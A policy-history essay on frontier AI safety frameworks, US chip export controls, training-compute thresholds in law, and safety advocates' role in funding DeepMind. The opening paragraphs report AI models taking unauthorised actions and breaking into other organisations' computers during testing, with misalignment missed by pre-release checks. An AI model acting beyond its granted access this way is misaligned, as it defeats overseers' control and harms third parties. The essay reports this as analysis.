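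Incidents prompted Anthropic's pauses. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the three break-ins it had disclosed in July and another case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that case, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Some of these environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring when most training resumed.

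The RSP could hardly have triggered these pauses, because it had never included a formal threshold for cyber attack. Version 3.0 also removed the earlier plan to keep assessing that ability. Even a cyber threshold might not have been enough, because the incidents also depended on how the models were inclined to behave. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also blamed weak operational security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Operational security is close to the ordinary security work that Karnofsky feared the old RSP had displaced.

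OpenAI's Astra decision is evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, though he could reply that delaying part of a company's work by a few weeks isn't a significant slowdown. Mowshowitz promised to say he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, and its pauses probably don't meet that standard. Without frameworks, both companies would very likely still have stopped work after their models broke into other organisations' computers, but OpenAI would have been less likely to single out Astra.

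### Laws that require a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. Developers can also sign the European Union's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign commit to having a framework. Anthropic claims that the principles behind the RSP and similar policies helped inform these rules. Williams and Freund go further, calling company frameworks a foundation for the rules.

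The claim is strongest for California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, was discussing responsible scaling by September 2023. His first major AI bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 required less, and by then most of the large developers it would cover already had frameworks, so they had little reason to fight it. This fits Karnofsky's observation that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. Without the frameworks, California would probably still have passed a transparency law after the veto, but that law might have covered only test results and incident reports. New York then brought its law closer to California's, so New York's law is only weak evidence that lawmakers would have reached the same design independently.

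Europe would have required written risk management even without company frameworks. The European Commission proposed it for high-risk AI systems in 2021, two years before the first RSP, and the AI Act itself obliges developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Company frameworks probably influenced the details, such as the code's use of model capabilities to define risk levels. Without them, the drafters might have relied more on general risk-management standards, as the critic of 2023 had wanted. Those standards call for an organisation to state how much risk it will accept, which most company frameworks avoid, so the code could have been stricter.

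The American laws have so far done more to make companies publish their frameworks than to make the frameworks stricter. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can rewrite its RSP without changing how it complies. A developer that materially weakens the framework SB 53 requires must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to restore what it removed.

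## Whether compute research led to the United States chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the best chips for training AI and from much of the equipment for making them. These controls limited what Chinese companies could build regardless of their safety promises, which no company's safety framework could do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank set up with money from the safety community's main funder, had recommended some of the measures, and several of its staff had moved to the White House. Controls of some kind would almost certainly have come without CSET, but CSET probably brought them forward by some months and helped to aim them at AI. A flaw in the rule wasted most of the first year.

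### What the rule did

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The chips split the arithmetic and keep exchanging results, so they need fast connections as well as fast processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that had both. The limits were 300 trillion operations a second and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. China could still buy powerful chips for games consoles, which don't need such fast connections.

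Anyone who wanted to sell a restricted chip to China needed a licence and could expect a refusal. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Every advanced chip factory used some American equipment, so the rule covered chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

Other limits applied to Chinese chip factories. Sellers now needed a licence to send certain advanced equipment anywhere in China. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser, more efficient chips. Sellers also needed a licence to send any item under American export rules to a factory making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond comparable limits. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help such a factory, even with foreign equipment. Chip factories rely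 on their suppliers' engineers for repairs and advice, and work at several companies stopped when American employees had to leave Chinese projects, CSET reported.

Allen explained why the government needed all these measures together. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, and banning only its chips would have sent those customers to Chinese designers. The government also stopped foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for those designers. It restricted equipment for Chinese factories to keep them from taking over the work, as well as the components China would need to build that equipment itself.

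The official reasons for the chip controls were nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, faster military decisions and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention AI systems escaping human control.

### From CSET to the White House

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes the grant of $55 million over five years that launched CSET. Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to have better advice about AI, including on the dangers of accidents and arms races. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services and before that had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, which took its total to about $102 million.

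CSET soon began publishing on chips. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) turned this argument into a detailed plan.

Matheny took senior technology posts at the White House in March 2021 and left in July 2022, three months before the rule came out, to run the RAND Corporation. Saif Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021. Tarun Chhabra, who had also been at CSET, was the council's senior director for technology when the rule came out, according to Brookings' *Global China* (2022).

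The table compares Khan's plan with what the government did.

| Measure | CSET plan, January 2021 | Rule of October 2022 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presume refusal below a chosen cut-off, with 16 nm among the options | Presumed refusal, with a cut-off at 16/14 nm | Close |
| Allies | Act with the other producing countries or not at all | The United States acted alone | Opposite |
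| Allied companies' factories in China | Exempt existing ones on conditions | Case-by-case decisions | Close |
| Repairs and know-how | Control technical data, so that suppliers can't offer repairs | Licences for Americans who help or service advanced factories | Same aim, stronger means |
| Foreign staff in American companies | Narrow controls and fast licences | No licence under the main new controls | Close |
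| Advanced AI chips | Allow civilian sales, monitor them and refuse dangerous users | Presumed refusal for nearly all buyers in China | Opposite |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No control | Missing |

The equipment controls look a lot like Khan's plan, but some of the resemblance comes from the technology. Transistor design changes at about 16 nanometres, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was only just getting past that point. Khan estimated that a 16-nanometre cut-off would affect $1.1 billion of equipment sales to China in 2021, compared with $7.5 billion for a 28-nanometre cut-off. Any official who wanted to hold China back without ruining American suppliers could have chosen 16 nanometres for the same reasons.

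The government did the opposite of what Khan had advised on chips. He wanted exports for peaceful commercial uses to continue, and warned that broad controls "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". He also proposed that sellers report who was buying AI chips, and that governments cut off buyers who developed AI unsafely. The rule included neither proposal, although they were the parts of his plan closest to the safety community's concerns.

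Comparing documents can miss influence that came through people, who may change their minds in office. Allen gave one reason they might have. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, used shell companies to get the banned chips and kept building supercomputers with them. Anyone who knew this had reason to doubt that the government could separate civilian buyers from military ones. But the staff moves are weaker evidence than they look, because an administration that already wanted to be tough on Chinese technology would naturally hire people who had written in favour of doing so.

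### The pressure that was already there

American officials were restricting Chinese companies' access to chips before CSET existed. In 2018 they banned American suppliers from dealing with ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, which had to halt its main operations until President Trump lifted the ban. Congress passed a new export-control law the same year. Officials were also pressing the Netherlands to block exports to China by ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to send one to China.

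The United States then restricted American suppliers' sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. The 2022 rule used the same legal mechanism more widely. The United States also restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020.

Several groups besides CSET also had this idea. China hawks in the first Trump administration saw American dominance in chip-design software and equipment as "a key policy lever", according to an analysis on the website of American Moment, a conservative organisation. By September 2020 the debate over equipment already had three established camps, which *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) labelled no restrictions, a balanced approach and technology decoupling. CNAS, another Washington think tank, recommended that the United States work with allies to deepen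 controls on equipment.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, recommended in its final report of March 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Matheny was one of its 15 commissioners, so its advice wasn't wholly independent of CSET's. But the chairman, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and the other members had many reasons of their own to worry about China. Schmidt's philanthropic venture paid for Allen's account of the rule, which praises the policy.

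In a speech three weeks before the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). CSET quoted him as saying that the United States would stop seeking "relative advantages" over its competitors and build "as large of a lead as possible". That aim is enough to explain broad controls on China's chip industry without any concern about AI safety.

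### What CSET's work probably changed

There seems to be at least a 90% chance that the United States would have had broad controls on chipmaking equipment by the end of 2024 even without CSET. By 2021 both parties wanted to restrict Chinese chipmaking, and the government had the legal tools to do so and had already used them against Huawei.

It is less certain when the controls would have come without CSET. The supply chain has more than 1,000 steps, and without CSET, officials would have depended heavily on the companies selling the machines to learn which ones China couldn't replace. If there was a 50% chance that the controls would have come at about the same time without CSET, a 35% chance that they would have come a year later, and a 15% chance that industry lobbying would have delayed them by three years, then CSET brought them forward by an expected 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.8 years, or nearly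 ten months. More than half of that comes from the possible three-year delay.

CSET probably had the most influence on the choice of AI as a target. Older controls on computers measured 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, including those for weapons design. The 2022 limit on chips also counted the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, and the limit on connection speed picked out chips for large clusters. Allen took this as a sign that the administration "believes the hype" about AI. The rule came out nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT, when few officials outside this network were thinking about the chips behind large AI models.

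Without CSET, a control on supercomputers would still have caught some of the same products, because Nvidia's A100 was good at both supercomputing and AI training. And once ChatGPT became famous, any administration worried about China would have considered controls on AI chips. CSET and the people around it, including Schmidt's commission, therefore probably brought controls on AI training chips forward by about a year.

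Much of that year was wasted. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It also made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, called the H800. The US government later concluded that these chips gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSIS (2025). Chinese companies could legally buy them until the US government revised the rule in October 2023.

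### Later changes to the controls

The rest of the policy moved closer to Khan's plan at first. He had insisted on acting with allies because Japan and the Netherlands could otherwise sell China what American companies no longer could. The administration acted alone and then negotiated. Both countries agreed to join in late January 2023, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain Sight*, which warned that acting alone could have "backfired disastrously" over the longer term.

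Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes two rules issued on 17 October 2023, one for chips and one for equipment. The chip rule dropped the test of connection speed and relied on processing power, both in total and per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, making it better for running models than for training them. In December 2024 the United States also restricted the most advanced memory.

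In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Under the rule, close allies could buy American AI chips with almost no restrictions, a large middle group of countries could buy a limited number, and adversaries such as China could buy none. The rule also restricted exports of the trained weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

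The new administration first tightened and then loosened the limits on Nvidia's sales to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for sales of the company's H20 chip, and in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case decisions.

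The H200 has six to seven times the processing power of the H20, and more than three times the limit set in 2023. Allen had expected the United States government to hold its limits constant while chips improved, so that China would fall further behind each year. The H200 decision ended that approach. By then the Chinese government was also limiting purchases, because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. It discouraged them from buying the H20 and at first told customs officers to keep the H200 out.

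### What the controls did to Chinese AI

DeepSeek's R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models in January 2025, was built on a model trained on 2,048 H800s, chips that the first rule had allowed. Many people took R1's success as proof that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence of the flaw in that rule than of how well the revised version worked. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, though the ban was also a convenient excuse for any shortfall.

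A simple calculation gives a sense of the possible delay. If the computing power behind the leading models grows by a factor g each year, a company with 1/k as much of it runs behind by

lag in years = ln k / ln g

If computing power grows fourfold a year (g = 4), close to the rate of recent years, a company with half the computing power is six months behind, one with a quarter is a year behind, and one with a tenth is about 20 months behind. So even a severe chip shortage delays a developer rather than stopping it. The calculation also overstates the effect of the controls, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and it leaves out how much a company short of chips can gain from better methods. Chinese companies could also smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres, a gap Khan had wanted to close in 2021.

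The controls on equipment have had a clearer effect. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington. But Khan had written that China could reach 7 nanometres without EUV machines, and that it would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine. SMIC has since made somewhat denser chips, at high cost. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC component inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. This suggests that Chinese factories could not make enough good chips.

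Much of this effect comes from the Dutch decision on EUV machines in 2019. CSET was only a few months old then and had published little on chips, so it can't take credit for what may be the tightest limit on Chinese chipmaking. China also had warning of the 2022 rule. Allen noted that China had been buying far more equipment than its factories needed, to stockpile it before sales stopped.

Critics think the controls pushed China to make its own equipment. In one version of this argument, from The Republic of Agora (2024), broad American restrictions "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American suppliers. Those efforts had begun before the rule, when Khan estimated China's chip subsidies at $15 billion a year. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* responds with the example of electric cars. Tesla faced no such controls and worked closely with Chinese suppliers, and more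 than 95% of the parts in its Shanghai factory now come from China, according to a Chinese state newspaper. China evidently replaces foreign suppliers when it can, with or without export controls. But CSIS attributes China's slower progress in chip equipment mainly to the difficulty of the technology. If that is right, China might have been nearly as far behind without the controls, which would also weaken the supporters' case.

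Together, the controls have probably set Chinese developers back by a few months to a year and a half. CSET accounts for only part of that delay, since most of the controls would have arrived within about a year without it.

### Whether they sharpened the rivalry

When Open Philanthropy funded CSET in 2019, it worried that American security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and arms races much more likely. Three years later, with CSET alumni working on technology policy in the White House, the government made the largest possible lead its stated goal. Open Philanthropy had hoped for officials who understood the risks of a race, but its grant may have made them better at competing in one instead.

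China's response partly supports this criticism. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and it later restricted rare earths. When the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 again, its commerce secretary linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets. Chinese leaders also learned from the controls that Washington saw AI as decisive for military power, which gave them a reason to spend more on it.

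Relations between the two governments had been worsening for years, however. The trade war began in 2018, and before CSET opened, China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. The two sides also kept talking after the controls. They met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan later told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the administration had tried to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from turning into conflict, and he thought this approach could survive very powerful AI. He was defending his own policy, but the talks are some evidence that the controls did not make agreements on AI impossible.

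The best argument that the controls made AI safer is that a lead gives American developers time to be careful, but this works only if they use the time that way. Holding back Chinese developers makes it a little easier for Anthropic to get the clear lead that would trigger one of its promises to delay. But OpenAI and Google are closer competitors, and the controls don't slow them down.

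## How training-compute thresholds entered law

Several laws use computing power to decide which AI models they cover, whereas the chip controls limit who can buy it. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The United States adopted one by executive order in October 2023 and dropped it less than fifteen months later. The European Union and California have thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. People with ties to the safety community publicly proposed the American figure before the government adopted it, and probably supplied some of the wording around it. The thresholds have had little effect on how the largest developers behave, because almost any law on powerful AI would have covered those companies.

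### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, running the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

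Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 (2024), which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's line of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the American line of 10²⁶.

A regulator who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and any computing outside the main training run.

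### From a graph to a legal figure

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) helped make training compute a standard way of comparing AI projects. OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. It counted additions and multiplications separately and ignored their precision, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Heim and Koessler, using more years of data, give a slower doubling time of about six months. OpenAI said the trend was a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the time, but it did not propose a rule.

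Detailed proposals for rules came in 2023. In March Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, described how governments could verify what companies were training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, developers would keep records to prove how they had produced it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. None of the laws discussed here requires this system.

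In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, though he thought a capability threshold would be more accurate. In July researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a compute threshold.

The best-known paper on the subject came too late to have caused the first laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute suits regulation because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few companies make the chips. It appeared in February 2024, more than three months after the American executive order, two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and about a week after California's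 first bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, SB 1047, was introduced. Some of its authors had made similar arguments earlier, so they may have influenced the laws even though the paper did not.

### RAND's part in the executive order

The American figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in public before *Frontier AI Regulation*. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had left the White House and was running the RAND Corporation when he testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023. His testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), recommended that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. In the transcript, other witnesses asked for public computing resources, support for open research, and legal protection for outside testers.

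In September his colleague Jeff Alstott, who had also worked at the White House, gave a Senate subcommittee his recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He suggested requiring developers to protect their models from theft once training reached 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times more than any earlier AI system had used. The order President Biden signed on 30 October included a reporting requirement for models above the same threshold.

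That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the part of the order that contains the threshold. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in Senator Ted Cruz's hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also wrote that, days before the signing, Matheny had said RAND helped draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting it. Both statements could be true if Matheny's colleagues did the drafting.

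Cruz overstated the overlap when he claimed that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model and the option of holding back unsafe ones, whereas the order only made developers share the results of their own tests. He also wanted cloud companies to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation, but the order's rules for cloud companies, as the White House described them to Congress, concerned foreign customers.

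Critics have also pointed to RAND's funding. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy in October 2023, for Matheny to spend as he chose. He had proposed the threshold four months earlier, so this gift can't explain his proposal, although Open Philanthropy had made another gift that April. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examines Matheny's hiring of a CSET colleague at the White House and acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

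The evidence that RAND influenced the order is stronger than the evidence that CSET influenced the chip controls. The order's threshold matches RAND's number, the order came soon after RAND's proposal, and RAND has acknowledged that it contributed. The broader idea depended less on RAND, because others were making similar suggestions. CNAS (2023) also urged the White House to track data centres that could train frontier models, though CNAS, like RAND, had taken grants from Open Philanthropy. Altman and *Frontier AI Regulation* made similar suggestions too. Without RAND, there was perhaps a 60% chance that the order would still have used a compute threshold, and a smaller chance that it would have chosen 10²⁶.

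### The thresholds in each law

| Law | Line, in operations | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, model tests, reduction of serious risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
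| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports and public information about new models, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with a $500 million revenue test | Duties close to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The American order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry. The Commerce Department began requiring reports by 29 January 2024 but published few details, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The department had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

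The EU's threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations does not pose the serious risks the Act addresses, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it does pose them. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

The California governor vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought a law based on models' size and cost could give people false confidence about smaller ones. SB 53 still kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the figure that Matheny had proposed in 2023 remained in use after the federal order ended. The New York legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a test based on $100 million of computing costs, which later amendments replaced with one based on revenue.

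### What lawmakers might have used instead

In Europe, the most likely alternative to a compute threshold was one based on the number of users. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society. Drafts of the AI Act from October 2023 applied the same threshold to widely used AI systems, with 10,000 business users as an alternative test. The final Act still lists user numbers among the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model.

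A test based on users would have covered ChatGPT in 2023 but probably not Claude, which was nearly as capable but had far fewer users. It also can't cover a model that a company is still using only internally. A $500 million revenue threshold has a similar weakness, since Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was well below that. California and New York partly avoid this problem by using revenue to decide which developers above the compute threshold have the heaviest duties.

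The US voluntary commitments of July 2023 applied to named companies and to future systems more powerful than existing ones such as GPT-4. An executive order without a compute threshold could easily have copied that wording. It would have covered much the same companies at first, but lawyers could have argued for months about whether a new model was "more powerful" than GPT-4.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has tried defining the activity instead. His draft statute describes frontier AI research as work intended to develop or train "advanced" models on extensive and diverse data. This definition would be less affected by changes in training methods, but a court would have to decide which models were advanced.

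Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, and the federal government has since moved towards them. Trump's executive order of June 2026 told officials to develop a classified way of measuring AI's cyber capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the order includes a voluntary 30-day review period but no new mandatory rules. Capability tests also need skilled staff, and CNAS (2026) reported that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025. In 2023 hardly any government could have run such tests, so a law based on them alone would have had to rely on the companies' own results.

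### How well compute tracks danger

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods let small models outperform larger ones, so a fixed threshold will soon miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones.

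Heim and Koessler accept much of this. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each link is loose. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

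They defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the total without seeing the model's design. Cutting compute to escape the law usually makes the model worse. Because compute is a crude measure, they argue that crossing a threshold should trigger fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the government and running tests, and that the test results should decide which safeguards the developer needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly argues that thresholds make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

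This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, but it is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to examine those. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an older example of such a gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Soviet Union designed one that would come down before completing an orbit. AI developers can end up below a threshold without looking for a loophole, because ordinary progress reduces the compute they need. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take an eighth as many two years later.

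DeepSeek's R1 had already nearly matched the best American models, although the model underneath it was trained with only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. That estimate is based on the 37 billion parameters the model used for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens it was trained on. Lowering the threshold would catch more such models but also more small developers, because Heim and Koessler found that the computing power a dollar buys for machine learning doubles about every two years.

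Training after the main run causes another problem. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave it out of the compute count, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% for large models. They also reported that improvements made after the main run could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Their advice was soon out of date. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its initial training. The EU and California sensibly count later training. Neither counts the compute a model uses while answering questions, although a model that works on a problem for longer can often do much better.

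### Whether the thresholds changed behaviour

The American order had little time to change anything. By most public estimates, the first models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations were released in early 2025, just after Trump revoked the order. Companies planning such models had to report them, but the leading ones were already testing for dangerous capabilities and had promised the White House they would share safety information. The order may have given officials earlier warning of large training runs, but there is no public sign that they used the warning to change a release.

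In Europe the duties are broader and have lasted longer, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have had similar duties under a test based on user numbers, capabilities or a list of names. Using compute as the test matters most for companies near the threshold. The French developer Mistral may be the best example. It had lobbied against strict rules for general models, and public estimates put its largest model of 2024 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice, which committed it to having a safety framework. If the threshold had been 10²⁶ FLOP, or 45 million users, Mistral would have had much less reason to sign.

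There is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a model small to avoid a threshold. Heim and Koessler would expect this, since a smaller model would usually be a worse product and complying with the duties costs little compared with a training run. It also means the thresholds have not slowed the growth of AI, though some supporters of compute governance had hoped they might eventually help do so.

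## The part of early AI-risk advocates in founding the leading AI companies

Lawmakers wrote compute thresholds with a handful of companies in mind. People worried about severe risks from AI had helped to start three of them, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made introductions, invested money, and argued that careful people should build powerful AI before careless ones did. Without them, a language model as capable as GPT-3, which came out in 2020, would probably have arrived one to two years later. OpenAI accounts for most of that difference.

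### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, wanted to build AGI with two colleagues, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They had no product or revenue, and most investors turned them down, according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an investor's blog.

Legg already knew the safety community. He had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and a Canadian offshoot of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had given him a $10,000 prize. In August 2010 he and Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. One of its funders was Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who ran a venture capital firm.

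*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis told the reporters he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, and planned to use his own past as a junior champion to get Thiel's attention at a cocktail party at Thiel's house. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind, about $2.25 million at the time. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, the two men met at the conference rather than the party, but the meeting depended on Yudkowsky's circle in both versions.

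Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also invested in DeepMind, but later than people often claim. According to a comment under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, apparently by Tallinn himself, his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk invested after meeting Hassabis in about 2012. When Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth, Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there.

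Yudkowsky's introduction probably changed little by itself. Hassabis was already determined to meet Thiel and was speaking at a conference Thiel helped fund, so someone else could have introduced them. The conference and the network around it would have been harder to replace. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), even inside Thiel's firm the investment needed a partner, Luke Nosek, to champion it at a time when most people thought AI was a dead end.

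But DeepMind needed an unconventional investor for only about two years. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton held an auction instead, and they went to Google for $44 million after bids from Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. Google, Baidu and Microsoft were bidding for commercial reasons. By the end of 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, an online essay about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

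If Thiel had said no, Hassabis would have had perhaps an even chance of finding the money elsewhere by the end of 2012. He had founded a company before, and £1.4 million was not a large sum. If he had not raised the money, he and Legg would probably have stayed in academic research until a technology company hired them. Google had started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011 without help from the safety community.

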